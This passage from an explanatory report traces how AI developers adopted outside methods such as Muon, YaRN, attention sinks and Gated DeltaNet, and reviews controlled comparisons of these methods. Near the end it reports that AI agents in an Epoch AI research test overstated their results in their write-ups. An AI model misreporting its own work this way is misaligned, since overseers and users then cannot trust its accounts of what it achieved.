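The update leaves the directions unchanged and, in each of five rounds, replaces every singular value x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 0.8 ends at 1.12, so a direction that started eight times stronger than another ends less than 1.6 times stronger. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* gives the usual range of final values as 0.7 to 1.3. The inventors accepted this imprecision because it let them stop after five rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly.

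Muon stores one average per weight, while Adam stores two, but each Muon step takes more arithmetic. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, with n smaller than m, Adam's arithmetic grows in proportion to mn and Muon's in proportion to mn². *Gram Newton-Schulz*, published on Tri Dao's website, estimates that Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration takes between 2% and 17% of total training time, depending on the setup.

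### Muon at Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was the first frontier developer known to have used Muon at scale. In February 2025, it described Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot changed Muon by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates for each matrix.

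The second change makes the size of updates consistent across matrices. If all n singular values of an n × m matrix equal one, where m is the longer side, the squares of its mn entries add up to n, so a typical entry has size 1/√m. Before multiplying by the learning rate, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix would therefore get updates of about 0.031 per weight and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix about 0.016. No single learning rate would suit both. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√m, which makes the typical entry 0.2 for every matrix. That is close to the size of AdamW's updates, so engineers could reuse learning rates they had already found for AdamW.

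Moonshot trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens and released the model and intermediate checkpoints. It reported that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same result. Other researchers have since tested such claims in controlled benchmarks, but Moonshot evidently found its own comparison convincing enough to use Muon in its flagship model.

It was unclear whether this would work. In April 2025, *Dion*, a paper from Microsoft Research, estimated how long Muon's calculations would take in a run like that of Llama 3 405B. With the software then available, orthogonalizing the largest group of matrices would take around 24 seconds per step, or roughly nine months over the run's million or so steps. An earlier estimate had put Muon's overhead at only 0.5%, but it assumed that chips would not duplicate each other's work, and the existing software couldn't avoid that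 duplication.

Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The shape of its matrices probably helps explain why Muon was practical at that size. Muon's computation per weight is proportional to the matrix's shorter side, which is 16,384 in the largest matrices of Llama 3 405B. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts, and the shorter side of an expert's matrices is 2,048. Developers happened to be moving toward this architecture, which reduces the computation Muon needs per weight.

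Scaling up made attention scores grow so large that they threatened to destabilize training. Moonshot responded with QK-Clip, which scales down a head's query and key weights if the largest score in that head exceeds a threshold. Moonshot reported that it then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

The table shows how these companies have changed Muon.

| Disclosed | Model | Developer | Main change |
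|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Moonlight | Moonshot | Added weight decay and matched the size of AdamW's updates |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Added a limit on attention scores |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Ran ten iterations in two stages instead of five in one |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Orthogonalized each attention head separately |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Orthogonalized each attention head separately |

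Z.ai also adopted Muon, for GLM-4.5 in 2025 and again for GLM-5.

DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster learning and better stability. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company still uses AdamW for the layers that convert tokens into vectors and back, the normalization weights and a few small components. It didn't need QK-Clip, because it applies root mean square normalization, an academic method older than Muon, directly to the queries and keys. This keeps the attention scores from exploding, a problem that had arisen with Muon.

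In its next model, DeepSeek split each layer's query matrix by attention head before orthogonalizing it. Standard Muon orthogonalizes the weights of all the heads together, even though the heads may be learning quite different things. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that splitting the matrix worked better and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further confirmation. The report also describes an optimizer for a new memory component called Engram, which follows the same steps as Muon but replaces Newton–Schulz with the Sinkhorn method of rescaling rows and columns. Companies are now improving Muon and borrowing from each other's versions, so a smaller share of the current method comes from outsiders, even as its use spreads.

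Outsiders are still contributing to Muon. *Gram Newton-Schulz* does for Muon roughly what FlashAttention did for attention, producing the same result with a calculation that suits the hardware better. Standard Muon repeatedly multiplies the full n × m matrix, while the new version works mostly on the smaller n × n matrix XXᵀ. Because XXᵀ is symmetric, the new version can also skip half the work in some multiplications. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, it needs 68% fewer operations than a typical implementation.

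The first attempt was mathematically correct but failed because it used the low-precision numbers that chips handle fastest, and rounding errors grew until the output became infinite. The researchers fixed this by recomputing XXᵀ partway through. The final version cut the time for orthogonalization by 40–50% and left the quality of the trained models almost unchanged.

*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon usually makes fast progress early in training and then slows down. Lowering the learning rate over time helps, but gives up some of the early speed. The evidence comes from a simplified mathematical model and a tiny network trained on Shakespeare, so it's unclear how much the slowdown matters in a run of trillions of tokens.

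The companies cited here that have documented their use of Muon are all Chinese and release their weights. This may reflect which companies disclose their optimizers more than which ones use Muon. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss names the attention software but not the optimizer. OpenAI hired Jordan, which shows interest in the work but doesn't establish which optimizer the company uses.

### YaRN in gpt-oss

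Evidence from architecture is stronger because users have to reproduce a model's architecture to run it properly. The two gpt-oss models are especially useful because OpenAI published their configuration and weights, although it scored zero for model information in the 2025 transparency index.

YaRN, one of the outside methods found in these reports and released weights, extends the length of text a model can handle. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research published it in September 2023 with two colleagues, including Honglu Fan, who was affiliated with both the University of Geneva and the nonprofit EleutherAI. Nous Research began as an online group of volunteers and is now a company.

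Most current models mark word positions with rotary position embedding, which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and help distinguish neighboring words. Others rotate too slowly to complete a turn within the training texts, so on a much longer text they reach angles that didn't occur in training.

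One solution is to slow down all the rotations, so that a long text covers the same angles as a short one did. But slowing the fast pairs makes the positions of neighboring words harder to tell apart. YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, fully slows the slow ones, and partly slows those in between.

Oakland University's teaching notes, *GPT-OSS*, reproduce OpenAI's reference code with its exact settings. A starting length of 4,096 tokens and a scaling factor of 32 give the 131,072 tokens that OpenAI advertises. Each attention head has 32 rotating pairs. Under the formulas, the 9 pairs that complete at least 32 turns within 4,096 tokens keep their original speed, the 14 that complete less than one turn are slowed by a factor of 32, and the other 9 rotate at a mixture of the two speeds.

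The code also multiplies the rotated queries and keys by 0.1 ln(32) + 1, or about 1.35. Since each attention score is the product of a query and a key, this multiplies the scores by about 1.8. The larger scores make attention more selective, which helps when the context contains many more tokens. A comment in the code links to the YaRN paper.

This is about as good as evidence of adoption gets, because OpenAI names YaRN, the code implements it, and removing it would give the model the wrong positions for long texts. Half the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. OpenAI needed YaRN for the other half, which attend to the whole text and which the company says it extended. OpenAI doesn't disclose in the release how much extra training on long texts it did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes YaRN's appeal to giving the model such a good starting point for long texts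 that it needs relatively little further training.

OpenAI disclosed its use of YaRN 23 months after the paper was published. By May 2024, eight months after publication, DeepSeek had already disclosed using YaRN to extend DeepSeek-V2's context window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

### Attention sinks

The second outside idea in gpt-oss addresses a side effect of softmax. Softmax makes the attention weights in each row sum to one, so every token has to attend to something, even if no earlier token is relevant. Guangxuan Xiao, an MIT doctoral student, found that models tend to put this unneeded attention on the first few tokens, whatever they are, and called those tokens attention sinks.

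Xiao recounts the discovery in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. As an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, Xiao was looking for a way to keep a chatbot running after a conversation exceeded the length it was trained for. Deleting the oldest tokens from the cache made models produce nonsense as soon as the very first tokens were gone. When the cache kept the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, models such as Llama remained stable over 4 million tokens, though they still couldn't recall the deleted text.

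Xiao's team then trained two small models from scratch, each with 160 million parameters. For one of them, every training text began with a special token to serve as a sink. That model needed only this one token to stay stable, whereas the ordinary model needed four. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that sinks appear universally in language models.

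Evan Miller, writing independently, had proposed another solution in a blog post in July 2023. Miller suggested adding one to the denominator of softmax, so that the weights could sum to less than one. OpenAI uses a more flexible version. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores in a row, the weight for token i in gpt-oss is

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

where b is a number that each head learns in training. Setting b to zero gives Miller's formula. Suppose a head finds four tokens, all irrelevant, and gives each a score of −2. Ordinary softmax would still assign each a weight of 25%. With b = 0, the four weights add up to only 35%, and with b = 3 they add up to less than 3%.

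The reference code contains one such number for each of the 64 heads in each layer. The larger model has 36 layers, so 2,304 of its 116.8 billion parameters are these numbers. Anyone can download the weights and check them, but a news report that OpenAI had "adopted MIT research" could not be checked this way.

It is harder to say whose idea OpenAI adopted. Xiao writes that the model card "explicitly attributes" the design to the MIT work, but OpenAI says only that the learned number is similar to both Miller's proposal and attention sinks, and cites both. The formula is closer to Miller's. However, in Xiao's tests, Miller's version with a fixed value still left models relying on several initial tokens, while a learned sink worked well. OpenAI's design combines Miller's change to the denominator with a learned value, but the card doesn't explain how the company arrived at it.

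The MIT paper also combines university and company work. Xiao, its lead author, was at MIT but did part of the work at Meta, and two of the other authors were Meta researchers. The method therefore came from outside OpenAI, but not from outside Meta.

Software makers adopted the idea much faster than developers trained with it. Intel added Xiao's caching method to its software in October 2023, about a month after the paper, and Hugging Face and Nvidia followed by January 2024. The method worked on existing models without retraining. OpenAI's version changes the calculation the model learns with, so the company had to choose it before training. The 23-month lag includes that decision, training, and any time OpenAI spent using the idea in models it hasn't described.

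A small change to a formula can be awkward to adopt if fast software is written for the old one. Hugging Face, for example, warns in its *GptOss* documentation that PyTorch's standard attention function doesn't support the learned sinks, and tells users to choose FlashAttention or another alternative.

Alibaba solved the problem differently in Qwen3-Next, which uses a learned gate to turn down the output of attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares this design with OpenAI's. Qwen3-Next also contains a more radical change that came from outside Alibaba.

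### Gated DeltaNet in Qwen and Kimi models

FlashAttention made attention faster without changing what it computes, so the number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by dropping the softmax. In 2020, Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues, mostly at Swiss research institutes, showed that the network can then keep a single matrix, H, as its memory of all earlier tokens. For each new token with key k and value v, the network adds vkᵀ to H, and reads from the memory by multiplying H by a query.

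The memory stays the same size however long the text gets. With vectors of 128 numbers, H has 16,384 entries per head. An ordinary key-value cache would hold about 33.6 million numbers per head after 131,072 tokens, 2,048 times as many.

But the simple version never removes anything. If two tokens have the same key and different values, reading with that key returns the sum of both. Researchers at the Swiss institute IDSIA addressed this in 2021 with the delta rule, which erases the old value before writing the new one. Gated DeltaNet adds a way to fade the whole memory:

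H_t = α_t H_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Both α and β lie between zero and one, and the network calculates them afresh for each token. If k has length one, reading with the newest key gives

H_t k_t = α_t(1 − β_t)H_(t−1)k_t + β_t v_t

With β = 1, v completely replaces the old value, and with β = 0, the network writes nothing. A low α clears the memory quickly, for example when the text moves to a new subject.

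Songlin Yang of MIT published the method in December 2024 with Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh of Nvidia, so it came from both academia and industry. Earlier that year, Yang and colleagues had worked out how to train the delta rule on many tokens in parallel. Without that, the network would have had to update its memory one token at a time, leaving graphics chips idle for most of a training run. The rule had been available for years, so inefficient training was probably what had kept developers from using it.

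Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, nine months after the paper came out, and kept the design in its Qwen3.5 models in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released in October 2025, uses a modified version that learns a separate rate of memory decay for each channel, instead of one rate for the whole head. The released weights confirm both uses, because the layers have different parameters from ordinary attention and need different code to run.

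Both companies kept one layer of full attention for every three linear layers, because a memory of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, while full attention can still look up an exact name or number. Moonshot reported that this mixture cut the cache by up to 75%, as one would expect if only a quarter of the layers need a cache that grows with the text.

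## Controlled tests of methods that were adopted and methods that were ignored

A technical report can prove that a developer used a method, but it rarely shows that the method was better than the alternatives. To find out, someone has to train models that differ in only one component and compare them. Researchers have run such tests on Transformer designs, optimizers and reinforcement learning recipes. The adopted methods usually did well, though often by less than their inventors claimed. A few methods with similar results have far fewer users.

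### Changes to the Transformer

By 2021, researchers had published dozens of changes to the Transformer, but the best-known models used few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). The team, mostly at Google, rebuilt more than 40 variants in the codebase of Google's T5 language model and compared them with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters.

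Each model trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text. The team then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and trained a separate copy to translate English into German. With a few exceptions, the variants matched the standard model in either parameters or computation. Nearly all other settings, including the learning rate, stayed the same. To measure random variation, the team ran the first eighth of pre-training five times for each variant.

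The table shows some of the results. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. SuperGLUE is a set of language understanding tests.

| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU activation | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| Root mean square normalization | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 |
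| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| ReZero initialization | 223 | 3.51 | 1.939 | 61.69 |
| Lightweight convolution | 224 | 4.07 | 1.989 | 63.07 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 |

Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. Some of the exceptions were small changes, such as a new activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) or a simpler normalization. Others added parameters or slowed the model down. The rest had been developed in the same codebase.

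Several of the methods that did best in the comparison are now standard. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU and root mean square normalization, and DeepSeek-V3 uses both, along with expert layers like those in the Switch Transformer. Of these, only the normalization came from a university. Noam Shazeer, who took part in the comparison, had proposed SwiGLU and helped develop the expert layers, so Google had people who already believed in those methods. The normalization had no such backers there, yet it lowered the loss and made training 5% faster, which is good evidence that it succeeded on merit.

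The success of methods from the same codebase is bad news for outsiders, whose methods almost never start out in a company's own code. Bugs in the rebuilt versions seem an unlikely explanation, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Perhaps people adjust a method until it works in the software they use every day, and some of the benefit disappears when someone else rebuilds it.

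Fixed settings may also have hurt some variants. Narang and colleagues tested this by trying 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt. The better one lowered the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. The team argues that a useful change should work without much tuning. That is a sensible rule for a company with one chance at an expensive run, but a company that follows it will also reject some good methods.

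### The same question in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over 12 tests. The standard deviation across three runs of the unmodified model was only 0.2 percentage points.

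Out of 19 changes, at least one will probably look good by luck, so the team required stronger evidence than it would for a single test. Two changes met this standard. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization steps, gained 0.7. HybridNorm then failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters.

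Even the result for Softpick is less certain than it looks, because the team treated the standard deviation from three runs as if it were known exactly. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the usual cut-off for 19 comparisons of 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

Frontier developers also use versions of three methods that the Tencent ranking would have led them to reject. Hyper-connections lost 2 points and failed at 3 billion parameters, but DeepSeek uses a stabilized version. Normalizing queries and keys gained 0.5 points, too little to pass, but DeepSeek also relies on it. Adding an attention output gate to this normalization gained 0.3 points, and Alibaba uses such a gate in Qwen3-Next.

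The developers weren't necessarily wrong. The test used texts of 1,024 tokens and the same training settings for every change, so it could miss benefits for very long texts or very large models. It also could not account for DeepSeek's repair of hyper-connections. A company can use a generic test to find methods that work without further effort, but one with enough engineers may prefer a method that needs more work.

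Tests that use little compute can also miss serious damage. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently, raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. A team that looked only at the loss could have thought the damage was minor.

### Optimizers with equal tuning

Optimizers are harder to compare because each needs its own learning rate and other settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. The inventors of many recent optimizers had claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

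The researchers, all at Stanford, suspected that some of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken their settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate in those settings made training up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

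To make the comparison fair, the team tuned every optimizer in stages:

1. On models with 130 to 520 million parameters, it varied one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. It did so for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. It identified the settings whose best values changed with scale and retuned only those, in six more combinations.
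3. It fitted curves to the results to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, it checked the prediction with a full search, which lowered the loss by no more than 0.003.

The best settings differed widely between optimizers. Lion, a memory-saving optimizer from Google, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Giving both the same value, as many earlier comparisons did, would put one at a disadvantage.

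The researchers defined the speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer used. No optimizer achieved a speedup above 1.4. The best were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which treat each weight matrix as a whole. They typically achieved about 1.3 on models up to 520 million parameters, but the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon no longer improved results on other tests. With the most training data, its average score was 66.98%, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

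Wen and colleagues then fitted a formula to the losses of both optimizers:

L(N, D) = αN^(−A) + βD^(−B) + γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each optimizer. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the formula with its published constants predicts a slightly higher loss for Muon (about 2.573) than for AdamW (about 2.571). The 0.002 difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.005 and 0.003), and the model would be almost six times larger than any the team trained. The formula therefore predicts a tie at best, and is weak evidence that Muon stops helping.

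In a study from the same month, Andrei Semenov, Matteo Pagliardini and Martin Jaggi reached a different ranking, with two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, beating Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's Stanford team used at least 400,000. Frontier developers use far larger batches than either team.

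### Muon in larger models

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested Muon at Nvidia with batches of 25 million tokens or more. Their two main models were mixtures of experts, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other with 72 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. For the larger model, the batch size was twice as large with Muon as with AdamW. The table shows scores in percent.

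| Tests | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 54.45 | 58.19 | 57.52 | 59.60 |
| Coding average | 62.22 | 62.23 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
| Mathematics average | 79.65 | 82.52 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
| Common-sense average | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

Muon did better in most areas but lost more than 3 points in mathematics on the larger model. The batch size also differed for the larger model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect.

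Muon's clearer benefit was at large batch sizes. In the Nvidia experiments, AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon remained stable at up to 100 million tokens. A larger batch lets a developer spread each step over more chips and take fewer steps. For 3 trillion tokens, doubling the batch from 25 to 50 million tokens halves the number of steps from 120,000 to 60,000. The Stanford measure covers only the data needed to reach a given loss, so it leaves out this time saving. Muon could therefore be more useful to a frontier developer than one would expect from a speedup of 1.1.

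The Nvidia team used Moonshot's method of matching the size of the updates instead of tuning each optimizer separately. This saves a lot of computing time but doesn't guarantee the best settings for either optimizer. The Nvidia study tested much larger models than the Stanford study, which used small models but tuned the optimizers carefully.

The shrinking advantage may also be fixable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that weight decay was the cause. They replaced it with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, plain Muon again gained about 10% over AdamW, while the modified version gained 20–30%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the modified version also finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but the researchers chose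 the settings for both runs by hand.

A method's benefit may show up only after fine-tuning. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on eight times as much data as Chinchilla scaling recommends. Models pre-trained and fine-tuned with Muon scored 33.8% on school mathematics and 36.2% on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 27.8% and 27.0% for models that used AdamW for both stages. Switching from AdamW to Muon only for fine-tuning didn't help in mathematics (26.4%) and helped only a little in programming (28.9%). Each score is an average of three fine-tuning runs, so the scores don't show how much the results would vary with a new pre-training run.

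A developer could still have rejected Muon after testing it with slow software. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), small models trained with Muon won every main comparison that used equal amounts of data. But on language, AdamW was ahead when training time was equal, because the reference code for Muon took up more than half of that time. Muon was also more sensitive to its configuration. On a measure based on the whole course of training, a randomly chosen configuration fell 13.66% short of the best one for Muon and 7.52% short for AdamW. Companies with good software and enough chips to tune Muon were therefore better placed to benefit from it than most outsiders.

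### Reinforcement learning recipes

In reinforcement learning, a short test can favor the wrong method because some recipes learn quickly but stop improving early. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to predict this. Its experiments took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the researchers fitted each recipe's results to this curve:

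r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing time, r₀ is the starting score, and A is the highest score the recipe can approach. C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises.

Suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point after 5,000 chip-hours. The other has a ceiling of 70% but needs 20,000 chip-hours to reach its halfway point. After 5,000 chip-hours, the faster recipe is at 35% and the slower one at 30%. After 100,000, the faster recipe is at 49% and the slower one at 62%, so a university group that could run only the short test would recommend the worse recipe.

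The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, its results closely followed the curve they had predicted from the early part of training. ScaleRL builds on DeepSeek's GRPO and uses CISPO, a loss function from MiniMax, another Chinese company. The recipe contains no new algorithm, and the researchers' contribution was to test existing methods together at a scale that few of the methods' inventors could afford.

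Model size also mattered a great deal. A large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Comparing recipes across models of different sizes could therefore easily credit an algorithm with gains that came from the larger model.

The fitted curves could help outsiders judge a method from a fraction of a full run. But it first took 400,000 chip-hours to show that the predictions could be trusted, and a curve fitted too early may not reveal the best performance a method can reach.

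### Three pairs of competing methods

Comparing two methods for the same problem may help explain why developers chose one over the other. The table covers three such pairs. The inventors released code for every method, so the availability of code alone can't explain which ones developers adopted.

| Method | Evidence at scale | Change to the software | Main benefit | Risk in a large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
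| FlashAttention | LLaMA, 65B parameters | Replaces one function | Faster attention, less memory | Very low, because the result is the same |
| Reformer and Performer | Mostly small models | Changes what attention computes | Less computation on long texts | A worse model |
| Muon | Moonlight, 16B | Needs whole matrices in one place | 1.1 to 1.4 times less data | Exploding attention scores |
| Sophia | No known frontier run | Needs estimates of curvature | Little below 0.5B parameters | Largely unknown |
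| Rotary embedding | PaLM, 540B | Rotates queries and keys before attention | Good quality, later easy to extend | Failure beyond the trained length |
| ALiBi | BLOOM, 176B | Adds a term inside attention | Can train on shorter texts | Distant text fades |

These explanations benefit from hindsight. Anyone who picks such pairs already knows which method was adopted, and can nearly always find a criterion on which it did better by trying enough of them.

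#### Exact and approximate attention

Reformer and Performer came mainly from Google in 2020. Reformer sorts similar queries and keys into groups and calculates attention only within each group. Performer uses random functions to approximate softmax, which lets it combine the keys and values once and reuse the result for every query.

Performer reduces computation more for longer texts. With N tokens and m random functions, ordinary attention takes roughly N/(2m) times as many multiplications as Performer. When m is 256, that is about 16 times as many for 8,192 tokens, but about the same number for 512. Most language models in 2020 handled at most one or two thousand tokens, so the benefit was modest.

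In the FlashAttention paper, Dao and colleagues compared all three methods on tests with fairly long inputs. FlashAttention scored 59.8 on average and ran 2.4 times as fast as ordinary attention. Performer scored 58.9 and ran 1.8 times as fast, while Reformer scored 57.6 and ran 1.3 times as fast. FlashAttention was better in both respects and also less risky to adopt, so the comparison can't show whether developers adopted it for its speed, quality or low risk.

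Alibaba and Moonshot later used linear attention, which suggests that the size of the savings matters. For texts of 100,000 tokens or more, the savings were evidently large enough to justify changing what the model computes. Companies weren't opposed to inexact attention in principle. Better versions of it had also appeared by then.

The winning method in this pair came from a university and the losing methods came from a company that could have tested them at any scale it liked, so a method's origin evidently doesn't determine whether it succeeds.

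#### Muon and Sophia

Stanford researchers published the optimizer Sophia in May 2023 and reported that it trained language models twice as fast as AdamW. Sophia estimates how sharply the loss curves as each parameter changes. It takes larger steps where the loss is flat and smaller steps where it curves sharply, and it caps the size of every step. Because estimating the curvature takes extra computation, Sophia does it only every several steps.

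Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup for Sophia on models under 0.5 billion parameters. The original researchers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise be. Sophia slightly overtook AdamW as models or datasets grew, so it may be useful at larger scale. Three of the four people who ran the new test had also worked on Sophia, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

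Of the three pairs, this one probably best supports the idea that developers adopt methods on merit, since Muon clearly beat AdamW at sizes where Sophia did not. But Moonshot disclosed its use of Muon seven months before the Stanford comparison came out, so that comparison can't have influenced the choice. Moonshot may have run private tests of both, or it may never have seriously considered Sophia.

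SOAP is a closer rival to Muon. Researchers at Harvard published it in 2024, a few months before the main write-up of Muon. In the Stanford tests, it performed about as well as Muon, and better when small models were trained on a lot of data. Khona and colleagues found that a modified version slightly outperformed Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model. If developers had chosen only by the loss reached with a given amount of data, SOAP should have become as widely used as Muon.

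However, SOAP is harder to use. Nvidia's version keeps six numbers in memory for each weight of a square matrix, compared with two for AdamW and one for Muon. The original version also updated part of its calculation only about every ten steps, using slightly outdated information. This caused temporary swings in the loss on a model with 621 million parameters and made training fail at 8 billion. Nvidia fixed the problem by recalculating at every step with the latest gradient, but a company that had tried the published code on a large model might have given up on SOAP.

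Muon wasn't easy to use either. With AdamW, engineers can split a matrix among chips however they like, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so Nvidia had to write a new system that assigns complete layers to different chips. Developers may have preferred Muon to SOAP because it was easier to use, but that can't explain why they switched from AdamW.

#### Rotary embedding and ALiBi

Both methods tell a model where words are in a text. Jianlin Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology published rotary embedding in April 2021. Ofir Press, Noah Smith and Mike Lewis, who worked at the University of Washington, Meta and the Allen Institute, published ALiBi four months later. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

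score = q_i · k_j − s(i − j)

Here i and j are the positions of the tokens, and s is a fixed number that differs between attention heads. In a model with eight heads, the values of s are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

ALiBi's main attraction was that a model could train on short texts and then handle longer ones. In the original tests, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1,024-token sequences did as well on 2,048-token sequences as an ordinary model trained at that length. It also trained 11% faster and used 11% less memory.

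BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, compared ALiBi with rotary embedding in a public controlled test before training its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. ALiBi gave better results, and BigScience adopted it, but most developers later passed it over. Google chose rotary embedding for PaLM in 2022, and Meta chose it for LLaMA in 2023.

ALiBi's penalty on distant tokens became a more important weakness as texts got longer. Even with the gentlest slope, a token 1,000 positions back loses 3.9 points, which reduces its weight by a factor of about 50. At 10,000 positions, it loses 39 points, or a factor of about 10¹⁷. A model would need an enormous difference in the rest of the score to find a name that far back. Rotary embedding has no such built-in penalty, and YaRN later made it possible to extend it to longer texts with little extra training. Rotary embedding also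 changes queries and keys before the attention calculation, so it works unmodified with fast attention code such as FlashAttention, while ALiBi requires a change inside that code.

These advantages may explain why developers kept rotary embedding, but not why they first adopted it, because PaLM and LLaMA handled only about 2,000 tokens. The LLaMA paper names GPT-Neo, a model family from the nonprofit EleutherAI, as its inspiration for using rotary embedding. EleutherAI had promoted the method, which others invented, and used it in open models. Meta may therefore have been influenced more by a working example than by a comparison with ALiBi. Once many developers had built on LLaMA's design, they also had a practical reason to keep its position encoding.

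### Inventing a method and implementing a published one

None of these tests measures how much a developer saves by using a published method instead of inventing its own, but an experiment with AI agents gives a rough idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to discover a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which human researchers had recently published. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models in the main test had not seen the paper.

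The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing time, but the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

This fits the view that a paper can save its readers a long search. An engineer who reads it knows which idea to try and roughly how much improvement to expect, while the agents had to find a promising idea among many that don't work. But the newer models were also more capable, so knowing the method may explain only part of their advantage. They still didn't fully match the method, which suggests that using a published idea can be hard too, as Nvidia found with SOAP.

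The test covered only one method, and AI agents are a poor substitute for a frontier developer's own researchers, who might have found the idea with fewer resources or already been working on it. A fairer estimate would come from comparing two similar teams with the same budget, only one of which had read the paper. The comparison would also need to cover many methods, including some that did not work, because developers also spend time and money trying those.

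## Outside interpretability methods in model audits and monitoring

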